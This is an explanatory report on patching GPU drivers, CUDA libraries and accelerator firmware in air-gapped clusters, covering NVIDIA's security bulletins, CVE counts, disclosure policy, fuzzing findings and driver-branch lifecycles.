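# Patching GPU drivers, CUDA libraries and accelerator firmware in isolated clusters

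## What gets patched on a GPU server, and how an update reaches an isolated cluster

A GPU cluster is a group of linked servers that do most of their arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for drawing images that now train and run most AI models. NVIDIA makes most of these chips and writes the software that operates them, including CUDA, its platform for general computing on GPUs. Like all large software, it has security flaws, and NVIDIA regularly releases corrected versions. An ordinary server can download these over the internet, but an isolated cluster has no internet connection, so its staff must fetch each file outside, check it, bring it in and install it. Banks, defence ministries and research laboratories accept the extra work because an attacker on the internet has no direct path to such a cluster.

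### What "isolated" means

Operators use "isolated", "offline" and "air-gapped" loosely. *Air-gapped systems*, a July 2025 article by the Norwegian assurance company DNV, defines an air-gapped system as one with no footprint on the internet or on any other system. DNV concedes that no modern system truly qualifies, since most have at least a remote-access tool or an interface that exchanges data with a neighbouring network.

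Patching an isolated cluster depends on how files get in. At some sites, staff copy files to a disk or USB drive outside and carry it to the cluster. Other sites use a one-way link, a network connection whose hardware (often called a data diode) lets data in but physically cannot send anything back. At some sites that call themselves isolated, the servers are on an internal network and get their updates from a mirror, an internet-connected server that keeps a copy of the vendor's download site.

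A connected mirror can pick up a new driver automatically within hours, but it leaves a chain of live connections between the internet and the cluster. Here, "isolated" covers only clusters that receive updates through hand-carried media or a one-way link. Such a cluster may well have its own package server, but staff fill it from the media or from the receiving end of the link.

A cluster behind a one-way link can't request a missing file or confirm that a file arrived complete. The sender therefore has to include everything the update depends on from the start, and someone has to report a damaged transfer by telephone or another channel. When updates arrive on carried media, a technician can bring out a list of what is missing, if the site's rules allow it.

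### Vulnerabilities, scores and signatures

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the designers meant to prevent. Publicly known vulnerabilities usually get a CVE number, an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, so that vendors and defenders know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187*, for example, records a "use-after-free" in NVIDIA's Linux driver. In this type of flaw, a program keeps using memory after releasing it, and an attacker who controls what is stored there next may be able to crash the machine, read its data or run their own code.

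The CVSS score rates severity from 0 to 10. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), a page from Croatia's national computer-emergency team, shows how the score is calculated for a related flaw in the kernel layer of the same driver. The attacker needs local access, meaning an account or running code on the machine, but only low privileges and no help from another user. A successful attack can compromise confidentiality, integrity and availability. These properties give subscores of 1.8 for exploitability and 5.9 for impact. The formula adds the unrounded subscores and rounds the sum up to the next tenth, which gives 7.8. The calculation doesn't consider where the server is, so the flaw has the same base score in an isolated cluster as in a public cloud.

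A patch is a change that removes a vulnerability. GPU driver patches normally come as complete new releases, so administrators look for the "fixed version", the lowest release in a numbered driver branch (such as R580) that contains the correction. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. To create a digital signature, the vendor signs the file's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's owner signed exactly that file, but not that the file is the latest version.

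### The layers of an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA sells complete eight-GPU servers as DGX. It also sells the eight-GPU board by itself, as HGX, to manufacturers such as Dell that build their own servers around it. Both kinds of server run much the same software. NVIDIA's *Software Deployment Workflow* divides this software into the CUDA toolkit, a user-mode driver and a kernel-mode driver. On Linux, the two drivers come in one package.

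The split between the drivers matters for security. The user-mode driver is a library, libcuda.so, that loads into each program and has only that program's rights. The kernel driver runs inside the operating system's kernel, where code can read or alter anything on the server. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, traced how work passes between them. The user-mode driver handles most requests alone, writing commands into memory and then signalling the GPU directly through a register called the doorbell. It calls on the kernel driver for operations that need operating-system privileges, such as mapping memory. Although the kernel driver handles fewer requests, a flaw in it can give an ordinary user control of the whole machine. Flaws there are also common. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reported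 that NVIDIA's bulletin of 30 September 2026 disclosed 98 CVEs in its display driver, with the kernel-mode layer and firmware among the affected parts.

Some firmware also comes with the driver, so an administrator who replaces the driver replaces that firmware as well. Recent GPUs contain a small GPU System Processor (GSP) that takes over initialization and management tasks from the main CPU. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, its firmware files are stored on the server's disk in a folder named after the driver version. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines how this firmware loads on a server with eight H100 GPUs. The kernel driver sends the firmware to the GPU, and a security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signatures before starting it.

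Replacing the driver means stopping every program that uses the GPUs. NVIDIA's *GPU Driver Upgrades* describes the steps for clusters that run its GPU Operator, an add-on for the container scheduler Kubernetes. The operator closes the server to new jobs, removes the jobs that are using a GPU, unloads the old kernel modules, loads the new ones, validates them and reopens the server. In NVIDIA's sample log, this takes about four minutes for one server, and by default the operator upgrades one server at a time. At that pace, a hundred servers would take nearly seven hours, not counting time spent waiting for long jobs to finish.

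When the driver is installed as an ordinary Linux package, Ubuntu's *NVIDIA GPU Driver Updates* recommends an immediate reboot, even after a minor update. Until the server reboots, running programs keep using the old version in memory, but new CUDA programs fail because the new user-mode files do not match the old kernel module, which is still loaded.

CUDA libraries rarely exist in just one place, because developers usually package them with their applications. For that reason, NVIDIA treats the toolkit as optional on servers that only run programs. An administrator can update the toolkit on every host without changing the libraries that jobs load. To patch those libraries, someone has to update the application or its container (a bundle of a program and its libraries) and then restart the job.

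The container toolkit connects such containers to the GPUs as they start. In *How to Reinstall or Downgrade NVIDIA Drivers*, the hosting company centron installs it as four packages, separate from the driver and the CUDA toolkit. The container toolkit needs root rights on the host, so a flaw in it can matter more than its small size suggests. Servers whose GPUs communicate through NVSwitch chips also run Fabric Manager, a service that configures those switches and must match the driver's version.

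The lowest layer is firmware stored on the devices themselves. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 separately versioned entries, from the GPUs' own startup code (the VBIOS) and the NVSwitch chips to power supplies and drives. That release includes security fixes for the GPU tray. Writing the tray's firmware takes about 11 minutes, and writing the motherboard's takes 35 minutes in parallel or nearly two hours in sequence. Some releases address reliability rather than security. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* describes a fix for a fault that hung GPUs after more than 60 days of uptime.

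New firmware takes effect only after a restart, and the type of restart depends on the component. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* calls for a cold reset of the whole system, not just the GPU, after updates to the GPU tray or the server's BIOS. The root-of-trust chips, which verify other firmware, and the small logic chips called CPLDs need mains power cut completely, either by unplugging every power supply or by switching them all off through an external power unit.

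The way network card firmware is packaged and installed varies by product. On the DGX B300, the ConnectX-8 firmware is part of the GPU tray's firmware set. NVIDIA also publishes it separately, and its *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* (2026) describes a long-term release that gets bug fixes and security patches for up to three years. In Lenovo's procedure for a rack-scale system, administrators write the same card's firmware one port at a time and then cut the power.

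The management controller, or BMC, is a small separate computer on the server board that can switch the server on and off and rewrite firmware whatever the main operating system is doing. In their threat model, Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls the host may reflash the GPU's VBIOS, and they list the BMC as one of the attacker's routes to the GPU. The server's manufacturer usually supplies the BMC's own firmware and may also control how NVIDIA's firmware is delivered. Dell repackages the HGX H100 board's firmware for installation through iDRAC, its management controller. In a *PowerEdge* support article, Dell warns that this update can fail while the server is off, because iDRAC does not then list the GPU board in its inventory.

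| Layer | Who ships it | Privileges | What replacing it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | NVIDIA, or a Linux distributor | Full control of the operating system | All GPU jobs; module reload or reboot |
| GSP firmware | NVIDIA, with the driver | Manages the GPU | Same as the kernel driver |
| User-mode driver | NVIDIA, with the driver | Those of the program using it | Same as the kernel driver |
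| CUDA libraries | NVIDIA, usually through the application's developer | Those of the program using them | The jobs that use them |
| Container toolkit | NVIDIA | Root, while a container starts | Usually no running job; new containers use the new version |
| GPU and switch firmware | NVIDIA or the server maker | Below the operating system | All jobs; cold reset, or power cut for some chips |
| Network-card firmware | NVIDIA or the server maker | Below the operating system; handles all the card's traffic | All jobs; cold reset or power cut |
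| Management controller | The server maker | Power and firmware of the whole server | The controller only; it restarts by itself |

### One fix, from publication to confirmation

Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) dates NVIDIA's notice of CVE-2026-24187, the use-after-free in the Linux driver, to 19 May 2026 and the CVE records to 26 May. TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* dates the corrected Windows driver from the same bulletin to 28 April. Patch lag is the time from a vendor's release of a fixed version to its running on a given machine. If the fixed Linux driver was released on a similar schedule, a team that watched only the CVE catalogue would already have had about four weeks of patch lag when the records appeared.

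Somebody outside the isolated cluster has to notice the announcement. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing among research institutions, relayed it to its members' security contacts and identified the Linux driver flaws as the most relevant to them. Its notice has the date 18 May, a day before the one in Vulners, so the bulletin's date is slightly uncertain.

The next task is to work out which servers need the fix, and a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, shows how hard that can be. It comes from a team that manages 11 Dell servers, including an eight-GPU HGX H100 machine, in a financial company's air-gapped network. The team has no NVIDIA support licence, and Dell had referred it to NVIDIA. It asks which of its driver versions already contain the fix, and whether it must patch at all when the flaw has a local attack vector.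 The team gives the flaw's CVSS score as 8.8. Under the CVSS formula, a local flaw gets that score only when the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component.

CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24199* (2026), a record kept by Luxembourg's incident-response centre, lists 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01 as the fixed versions for another flaw in the same batch. If the same minimum versions apply to CVE-2026-24187 on data-centre GPUs, three of the 11 servers were already safe with 580.173.02, and the other eight needed an update. One of the eight ran 575.57.08, from a branch with no fixed version in that record, and would have to move to another branch. An administrator has to know this before downloading the update, because the wrong package means a second transfer into the isolated cluster.

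Anyone can download NVIDIA's Linux drivers, whereas DGX firmware comes from the company's Enterprise Support Portal. Staff then compare hashes, verify signatures and scan the files for malware, often on a dedicated machine. They transfer the package on media or through the one-way link and put it on an internal server for distribution. In NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process*, written for a rack-scale system, administrators copy the signed packages into a specified folder on the cluster's head node, from which the management software installs them on the other machines.

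A careful site tests an update on one server before installing it on the rest. It checks that all eight GPUs and Fabric Manager start, then runs a familiar job to look for errors or lost speed. Few sites will keep an eight-GPU server spare, so the test may take a machine out of production. The remaining servers have to wait for a maintenance window. If driver and firmware updates are both due, it makes sense to apply them together, since either one stops running jobs.

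The last stage is to confirm what is running, which can differ from what is on the disk. NVIDIA's *Driver Installation Guide*, which now covers branch 620, instructs administrators to check that the module has loaded and that the system detects its devices. The command `nvidia-smi -q` reports the GSP firmware version in use. These checks don't cover the CUDA libraries inside containers, so staff have to inspect the container images separately. They also have to read the device firmware versions after the reset or power cut, because a chip can store the new firmware while still running the old.

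## How vendors announce fixes, and how often

That sequence can't start until someone outside the cluster learns that a fix exists. NVIDIA announces fixes mainly through security bulletins, which are dated notices about one product or product family. Each bulletin lists the flaws by CVE number, with a short description and a score for each, and gives the affected versions and the fixed versions to install. A driver bulletin covers several fixed versions. For the May 2026 bulletin, Vulners lists three for Linux and three for Windows, one per driver branch, and more for vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing a physical GPU among virtual machines.

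### NVIDIA's disclosure policy

Under NVIDIA's published policy, dated February 2022, its Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) asks outside researchers to report flaws privately and to withhold the details until the company has released an update or a mitigation. NVIDIA grants a CVE number when it has resolved a flaw in its product code and customers must download the fix. For a flaw in its cloud services, which it can repair without the customer, it normally just mentions the finder on a web page instead of granting a CVE number. Nearly every NVIDIA CVE number therefore corresponds to a fix that an isolated site has to fetch.

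NVIDIA scores flaws under CVSS version 3.1 and publishes only the base score. It says in its policy that its risk assessment is an average over many kinds of installation, and it leaves customers to work out a score for their own network. For a flaw in a third-party component, NVIDIA usually adopts the score from the component's maker.

Other organizations can rate the same flaws very differently. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) applies CVSS 4.0 to the May 2026 driver flaws and puts all 15 in its own "low" category, while TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that most of them were labeled "high". A script that imports only "high" entries would keep most of the flaws under the ratings TechRadar reported and discard all of them under Cybersecurity Help's.

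NVIDIA normally publishes a bulletin once it has a fix. Before posting one, PSIRT confirms that sufficient updates or workarounds exist, or that the company plans to announce them later. NVIDIA's policy sets no deadline for this. Response times depend on the severity of the flaw, the product, the development and testing cycles, and whether the fix has to wait for a major release. NVIDIA also warns that it may leave some flaws unaddressed. In a January 2026 bulletin, according to Vulners, which mirrors NVIDIA's bulletin list, the company disclosed a flaw in runx, a tool near the end of its life, and announced that it would not release a patch.

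NVIDIA's policy provides for one faster kind of announcement, the Security Notice. NVIDIA may issue one when a flaw has drawn wide public attention, when working attacks probably exist, or when it expects attackers to use the flaw soon. A notice can come out before the patches are complete, so an isolated site may have no patch to carry in and may only be able to respond by restricting who can run jobs.

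NVIDIA does not distribute exploit code or share the findings of its internal security tests, and it gives no details of a flaw beyond those in the bulletin and related documents such as release notes. This policy leaves customers to judge whether they really have to patch, which is what the team with 11 air-gapped Dell servers asked on NVIDIA's forum.

### The move to GitHub

NVIDIA announces on its bulletin page that from 1 October 2026 PSIRT, its product security team, "will only publish security bulletins on GitHub". But in the same announcement it promises that all bulletins will stay available on its Product Security website, with the two sources running in parallel. Both statements were still on the page on 1 December 2026. The GitHub bulletins come in three formats: Markdown, for people to read; the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard layout that software can process;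 and the CVE catalogue's own record format.

NVIDIA's promise of parallel access is the more reliable guide for anyone looking for a bulletin, since NVIDIA makes it twice and explains its purpose. The word "only" makes most sense if GitHub is now where NVIDIA issues the full documents, while the website continues to list them. Links in press reports fit this reading. Security NEXT's report on the driver bulletin of 30 September links to NVIDIA's older support site, but its *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026), on a bulletin of 24 November for small embedded computers, links to GitHub. Two links are thin evidence, and they can't show that the support site lacks a copy of the later bulletin. NVIDIA also says that coverage will expand across product lines over time, so GitHub may not have everything yet. It seems safest to import the GitHub files and check them regularly against the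 website's list.

A GitHub repository is convenient for an isolated site because Git, the version-control program it uses, can pack a whole repository into a single file called a bundle. Staff copy NVIDIA's repository to an outside workstation, create the bundle, scan it and carry it in, and a server inside unpacks it into a complete local copy. Later bundles need to contain only the changes. Over a one-way link, the receiving server can't report which changes it already has, so the sender should make successive bundles overlap or send everything each time.

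NVIDIA files the bulletins by year and number, but the numbers don't follow the order of publication. Bulletin 5894 is dated 24 November, while stack.watch, a site that tracks vulnerability records, lists 5910 for 3 November and 5929 for 17 November. A script that looked only for numbers higher than the last one it processed would miss 5894. Using Git's record of changes to find new bulletins avoids this problem.

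Once the files are inside, CSAF saves the most work. For each flaw, a CSAF file can list which product versions have it, which ones fix it and what the customer should do. A script can compare this with the site's inventory and print the servers that need an update, which is roughly what the team with the Dell servers was asking NVIDIA to do by hand. The script has to compare versions within each branch. That team's driver, 575.57.08, has a higher number than the fixed version 535.309.01, but the CVE record listed no fixed version for the 575 branch.

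*NVIDIA Product Security*, a searchable index built from NVIDIA's bulletins, consists of static pages that an isolated site could copy to an internal web server. As of April 2026, it covered only a selection of the bulletins (43 bulletins and 134 CVEs over five years), so someone who took it for the full list would miss fixes.

CVE records may now follow bulletins more quickly than they used to. In May 2026 they came a week after the driver bulletin, and the publication date on Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24193* (2026) confirms the gap for one of them. For November, stack.watch lists the same date for the CUDA Toolkit bulletin and its CVE, and the bulletins of 17 November also share their date with their CVEs. If this continues, a site that follows only CVE records will lose little time compared with one that reads the bulletins. Both can still be weeks behind the driver's release.

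### Driver and CUDA bulletins

NVIDIA published at least five GPU driver bulletins between July 2025 and September 2026. The gaps between them ranged from 11 to 19 weeks.

| Driver bulletin | Days since the previous one | CVEs | Highest CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2025 | – | at least 7 | – |
| 8 October 2025 | 76 | at least 6 | 8.2 |
| 28 January 2026 | 112 | at least 4 | 7.8 |
| 19 May 2026 | 111 | 15 | 8.8 |
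| 30 September 2026 | 134 | 114 | 9.9 |

The first three counts are minimums because they come from partial lists. Dell's *DSA-2025-241* (2025), a notice for its PCs, lists seven of the July CVEs. For October, the index *NVIDIA Product Security* shows six, and the UAE Cyber Security Council lists a score of 8.2 for a flaw in how the driver loads Windows libraries. For January, Dell's *DSA-2026-015* (2026) lists three CVEs, and the index adds at least one in vGPU software, which ordinary PCs don't run. An earlier driver bulletin, covered in TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms eight high-risk vulnerabilities in GeForce drivers, urges everyone updates*, was of similar size, with at least eight serious flaws.

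TechRadar counted 14 flaws for May 2026, and Cybersecurity Help counted 15. The CVE numbers show that 15 is correct: CVE-2025-33221, CVE-2026-24182, CVE-2026-24187, and the twelve from CVE-2026-24190 to CVE-2026-24201. The most severe was CVE-2026-24187, with a severity score of 8.8. Some of the 15 matter only to sites that use virtual machines. For example, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* describes a memory error in the virtual GPU manager.

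The September bulletin was much larger. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) counts 98 flaws in the driver and 16 in vGPU software. Of these 114 flaws, one was critical, 76 were high and 37 were medium. Security NEXT lists 63 high and 35 medium flaws for the driver alone, which leaves 13 high, two medium and the critical one for the vGPU software. The critical flaw, CVE-2026-47574, scored 9.9 and affects the vGPU manager on Linux. A cluster that gives whole GPUs to jobs running directly on the servers doesn't need this component, so the 9.9 score isn't relevant to it.

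The bulletin covered more than Maxwell, Pascal and Volta, but these three old GPU generations get a separate release, and HardverFokusz.hu presents the fixes as an update for them. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA has ended regular driver support for these generations and plans security updates through 2028. Volta includes the V100, once the standard data-centre GPU for training AI models, so sites that still run V100s can plan for security updates to end after 2028.

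The CUDA Toolkit has its own bulletins, at least three of them since September 2025:

- **23 September 2025.** The index *NVIDIA Product Security* shows 11 CVEs. One is in cuobjdump, a tool for inspecting compiled GPU programs. Cybersecurity Help split the bulletin into several notices, among them Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025092950* (2025) with eight flaws, Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025092948* (2025) with three and Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025092925* (2025) with one. They add up to 12, so the true count is probably at least that.
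- **20 January 2026.** The fix was version 13.1 of the toolkit. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Merlin) Products January 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) gives a score of 7.3 for CVE-2025-33229, the highest in the bulletin. This flaw is in a Windows development tool, so it doesn't touch a Linux cluster.
- **3 November 2026.** stack.watch ties one CVE to this bulletin, a division by zero in the image library nvJPEG that can crash the program using it.

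Few of NVIDIA's security bulletins concern the driver or the CUDA Toolkit. Vulners lists 33 NVIDIA bulletins from January to early June 2026, of which two covered the driver and one the toolkit. Most of the others covered AI software such as NeMo, Megatron-LM and the Triton Inference Server, which had three. Eight of the 33 included a flaw scored 9.0 or higher, and none of those eight concerned the driver or the toolkit. A cluster with a fully patched driver can therefore still have its worst known flaw in a framework that a research team installed.

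NVIDIA has no fixed monthly date for its bulletins, but it usually publishes them on a Tuesday, as it did with 30 of the 32 from January to May. The January and September driver bulletins were exceptions, both published on a Wednesday. NVIDIA sometimes releases several bulletins on the same day, with seven on 24 March and six on 19 May. An isolated site that collected the feed every Thursday would have picked up nearly all the bulletins within two days.

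### Why the totals rose

stack.watch counts 34 CVEs in all NVIDIA products for 2024, 174 for 2025 and 418 for 2026 up to late November. The direction is right, but the figures are shaky. NVIDIA's own acknowledgements credit finders with 39 CVEs in what appears to be the list for 2024. That is already more than stack.watch's total for the year, and it leaves out any flaw without a credited finder. The 2024 baseline is therefore too low, and the rise from it looks steeper than it was.

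The figure for 2026 may be too low as well. Around June, GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, listed 327 NVIDIA records for the preceding 180 days. Adding the 114 from September gives 441, more than stack.watch's total for nearly eleven months. GCVE's figure may include old records that NVIDIA only revised, so it can't replace stack.watch's. It seems safe to say that NVIDIA disclosed well over twice as many flaws in 2026 as in 2025, and that roughly a quarter of the 2026 flaws were in the September bulletin.

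Part of the increase comes from new products. The site stack.watch lists eight CVEs dated 3 November 2026 in Slurm, which many clusters use to queue jobs and NVIDIA now lists as its own. It lists 13 more from two weeks later in OpenShell, software for running AI agents in restricted environments. Together, the two products account for 21 of the 50 most recent NVIDIA CVEs on the site. In August, *Adobe and Nvidia Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reported several NVIDIA advisories at once, some for critical flaws. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) names the products as OpenShell, a related agent tool called NemoClaw, the network manager UFM and the desktop computer DGX Spark. Cybersecurity Help's *Software catalogue for nVidia* lists 120 NVIDIA products.

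NVIDIA disclosed 15 driver CVEs in May, 111 days after its previous driver disclosure, and 114 in September, 134 days after that. This is about six times as many per day. New products can't explain the increase, because NVIDIA has maintained the driver for decades.

Better methods of finding flaws, most obviously AI, could produce such a jump. NVIDIA's acknowledgements, in a copy from August 2026, contain only scattered evidence for this. They credit CVE-2025-33250 jointly to a Tencent team, three named people and the Atuin Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine. They also thank an AI agent from the security company Wiz, but without a CVE number. Finders don't have to disclose their tools, so the credits only set a lower limit on the use of AI. One researcher, Navtej Kathuria, has 16 CVEs in the newest list, 11 of them with consecutive numbers. Either an automated search or one person working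 patiently through a single product could produce that pattern. The copy also predates the September bulletin, so it doesn't show who found those 98 driver flaws.

NVIDIA might instead have changed how it assigns CVEs, either by giving them to flaws it once fixed quietly or by splitting one flaw into several. The evidence for this is weak. NVIDIA's policy on CVE numbers is still dated 2022, and its in-house attack team was already credited with 20 CVEs in that year's list. If the company had begun assigning CVEs to trivial flaws, the average severity score should have fallen, but stack.watch shows it rising from 6.74 in 2025 to 7.33 in 2026. Nearly two-thirds of the September driver flaws were also rated high. Splitting is harder to rule out because it would leave the average unchanged.

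Wider coverage accounts for some of the overall rise. More productive searching for flaws seems the most likely cause of the driver's increase, but nothing NVIDIA has published confirms it. For planning, it matters whether this is a one-time clearance of old flaws, after which the numbers could fall again, or a lasting improvement in search tools, which would make bulletins of this size normal.

### What automated testing found in the CUDA libraries

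*Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) describes a fuzzing tool built at NVIDIA. Fuzzing means feeding a program many altered inputs and watching for errors. It has long been routine for ordinary software but is still rare for GPU programs.

cuFuzz starts with a few valid files, such as images, and changes them at random. It runs the complete program on each altered file and records which paths the code takes, both on the main processor and on the GPU. Files that reach new code go back into the pool for further changes. A selection of them also goes through error checkers, which look for memory accesses outside the permitted area, reads of memory that nothing has yet written to, and threads that interfere with one another. The checkers have to run as separate processes because NVIDIA's GPU tools can't share one.

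Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis tried eight configurations on 14 programs, three times each for 24 hours, which took 8,064 GPU-hours. They found 43 previously unknown bugs. Of these, 19 were in production libraries that NVIDIA distributes without source code:

| Library | Purpose | Bugs | Status at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| nvJPEG2000 | Reads JPEG 2000 images | 9 | Fixed |
| nvTIFF | Reads and writes TIFF images | 5 | Fixed |
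| cuDNN | Neural-network operations | 3 | Confirmed, not yet fixed |
| nvJPEG | Reads and writes JPEG images | 2 | Fixed |

Of the 19, six were writes outside the permitted GPU memory, seven were reads of uninitialized memory, three were conflicts between threads, and three crashed the program on the main processor. Most of these errors are silent in normal use. A standard fuzzer without the GPU checkers found only 11 of the full 43, all on the main processor, and conventional testing could miss the rest for a long time.

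The method also avoids many false alarms. Earlier tools tested GPU functions one at a time with arbitrary arguments. When Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis applied that approach to the nine open-source programs, it reported 16 errors that could never occur in the complete programs, because the surrounding code would have rejected the input. It also missed eight of the 14 real GPU bugs that cuFuzz found in them.

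Not every bug is a vulnerability. A read of uninitialized memory in cuDNN may only spoil a result, and Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis weren't trying to build attacks. Bugs in the image libraries are more serious, because those libraries process files that often come from strangers. An isolated cluster that trains on images collected from the internet brings in millions of such files, and a malformed one passes through the barrier as easily as any other. A virus scanner that looks for known malware wouldn't normally stop it.

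The study also shows that bulletins are a limited guide to when to update. By the time it was published, developers had issued new releases that fixed 40 of the 43 bugs, and they can fix an ordinary bug without assigning a CVE number or publishing a bulletin. A site that updates its CUDA libraries only after a bulletin may miss fixes that have been public for months, some of which could later turn out to matter for security.

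### Why CVE counts are a poor measure of work

Installing the September driver fixes all 98 driver flaws. Installing the May version fixed up to 15 and took just as long, because it required the same transfer, the same test on one server and the same interruption of jobs. A site that skipped the May version would normally get both sets of fixes by installing the September one, but its servers would have had the flaws fixed in May for another four months.

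Small bulletins can take far more work. The CUDA Toolkit bulletin of 3 November seems to contain a single, fairly mild flaw in nvJPEG, but applications carry their own copies of that library. Staff have to find every container that includes it, ask the container's developers for a rebuild, and bring each new version into the cluster. A cluster with 60 container images might need 60 checks for one CVE. Vulners also lists a March 2026 bulletin for a small control chip in the B300 GPU, with a top severity score of 5.9. The fix is new firmware, and installing it stops every job on the server.

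The amount of work depends on the number of separate packages to bring in, multiplied by the number of machines or images that hold each one, and on the type of restart. The 21 CVEs in Slurm and OpenShell therefore mean two products to update, and a cluster that doesn't use OpenShell can ignore 13 of them. The other eight deserve attention at any site that uses Slurm. One would let a user reach servers outside the job's allocation, and another could expose authentication keys.

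A long list does take more time to read. Finding which of a bulletin's 114 entries concern Linux, physical servers and the site's own GPUs could take hours. CSAF files are most useful here, since a script can do the first pass. If every server needs the new driver, there is little reason to study the 98 flaws one by one, except to judge how urgent the update is.

### How other companies publish and pass on fixes

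Computer makers that build NVIDIA's products into their machines publish their own notices. For the July 2025 driver bulletin, a German government advisory in CSAF format, hosted by CIRCL, dates NVIDIA's notice 24 July, Dell's 25 July and Lenovo's 13 August, 20 days after NVIDIA's. For October, a similar file at GCVE dates NVIDIA's notice 8 October, HP's the 9th, Dell's the 10th and Lenovo's the 14th.

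Teams that wait for a driver package from a manufacturer such as Dell may get the fix weeks after NVIDIA's bulletin or a few days before it. For the January 2026 bulletin, Dell dates one of its corrected drivers to 12 March, 43 days after NVIDIA published. For the May bulletin, Dell's *DSA-2026-169* (2026) dates a corrected driver to 14 May, five days before NVIDIA published.

The reissued notices are also shorter and use different version numbers. Dell's May notice lists five of the 15 CVEs and gives the corrected driver as 32.0.15.9608, which is how Windows writes NVIDIA's version 596.08. NVIDIA's minimum fixed version for that branch was 596.36. Dell may have received the fixes in an earlier build, but a scanner that checks only for NVIDIA's minimum would report a PC with Dell's driver as vulnerable.

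These Dell notices cover PCs, including gaming models, not GPU servers. The closest evidence for servers is that Dell referred the air-gapped team to NVIDIA. An operator should therefore follow NVIDIA's feed directly for the GPU driver and treat the server maker's notice as a second source. Firmware is different because the server maker often controls the package.

AMD and Intel, which also make data-centre accelerators, use numbered bulletins too, labelled AMD-SB and INTEL-SA. Through 2025 they published on a more regular schedule than NVIDIA. Both released many of their bulletins on the second Tuesday of the month, when Microsoft issues its patches, and Intel published most of its own in quarterly batches. An isolated site can schedule staff and transfers around these dates. The Linux kernel includes open-source drivers for AMD and Intel GPUs, so a fix may also arrive in an ordinary kernel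 update from the Linux distributor. A site that already brings in those updates regularly may not need a separate download, but its staff then have to watch the distributor's notices as well as the chip maker's.

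## Installing driver and CUDA updates offline

A patched driver is specific to one driver branch, so staff must bring the file for the branch installed on the server into the isolated cluster. Some branches have no patched driver.

### Driver branches and their end dates

NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* describes three kinds of driver branch for data-centre GPUs. A new feature branch comes out about every quarter for early adopters and has no set support period. A production branch comes out about every six months and gets quarterly bug fixes and security updates for up to a year. A long-term support branch is a production branch that NVIDIA maintains for three years, and each hardware generation gets at least one.

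NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* gives these end dates:

| Branch | Kind | Support ends | Highest CUDA major version without extra packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term support | June 2026 | 12 |
| R580 | Long-term support | June 2028 | 13 |
| R595 | Production | March 2027 | 13 |
| R610 | New feature | August 2026 | 13 |

Two of the four branches had expired by December 2026. The list stops at R610, although newer branches exist. NVIDIA also publishes its release data in a machine-readable file, releases.json. Staff can carry this file into the cluster with the security bulletins and have a script warn them months before a branch expires.

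For most isolated clusters, R580 looks like the best choice at present. It has about 18 months of support left, while R595 has less than four, so a site that needs two months to transfer and test a new branch would get little use out of R595. NVIDIA promises long-term branches only "critical security updates, on a reasonable effort basis". If "critical" meant a CVSS score of 9.0 or more, few driver flaws would qualify. In practice, NVIDIA has also fixed less severe flaws. It released a fixed R535 version for the May 2026 bulletin, in which the highest score was 8.8.

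Some hardware cannot use R580. CUDA 13.4 added library support for NVIDIA's new Rubin GPUs, and NVIDIA requires R615 or later for platforms first enabled in that release. Khan reported in *NVIDIA Is Cutting Off Driver Support For GTX 700, 900, and 1000* that R580 is the last branch for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations. TweakTown reported that these GPUs would get security updates through 2028, but for a V100 it is safer to plan around the branch's own end date of June 2028.

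### Moving off an expired branch

NVIDIA disclosed 98 driver flaws on 30 September 2026, three months after support for its R535 branch was due to end. If support ended on schedule, R535 has no fix for any of them, and owners of servers still running it have to install R580 or another supported branch.

The air-gapped team with 11 Dell servers had this problem on the machine that ran driver 575.57.08. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* release notes list that version as the minimum Linux driver for CUDA 12.9 Update 1. The driver may well have come with the toolkit's installer, because NVIDIA used to bundle the two. Someone who wanted a newer compiler could end up on a short-lived branch without choosing it. Since CUDA 13.4, NVIDIA no longer bundles the driver on Linux, so an isolated site has to fetch it separately but is less likely to change branch by accident.

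Updates within a driver branch are usually small. NVIDIA's notes for version 580.126.16, for example, describe a fix for a memory-copying fault on Arm processors and a temporary workaround that reduces how often one part of the GPU sends certain lifetime data to another, from every 20 milliseconds to once an hour. The driver disables the workaround when it detects corrected firmware.

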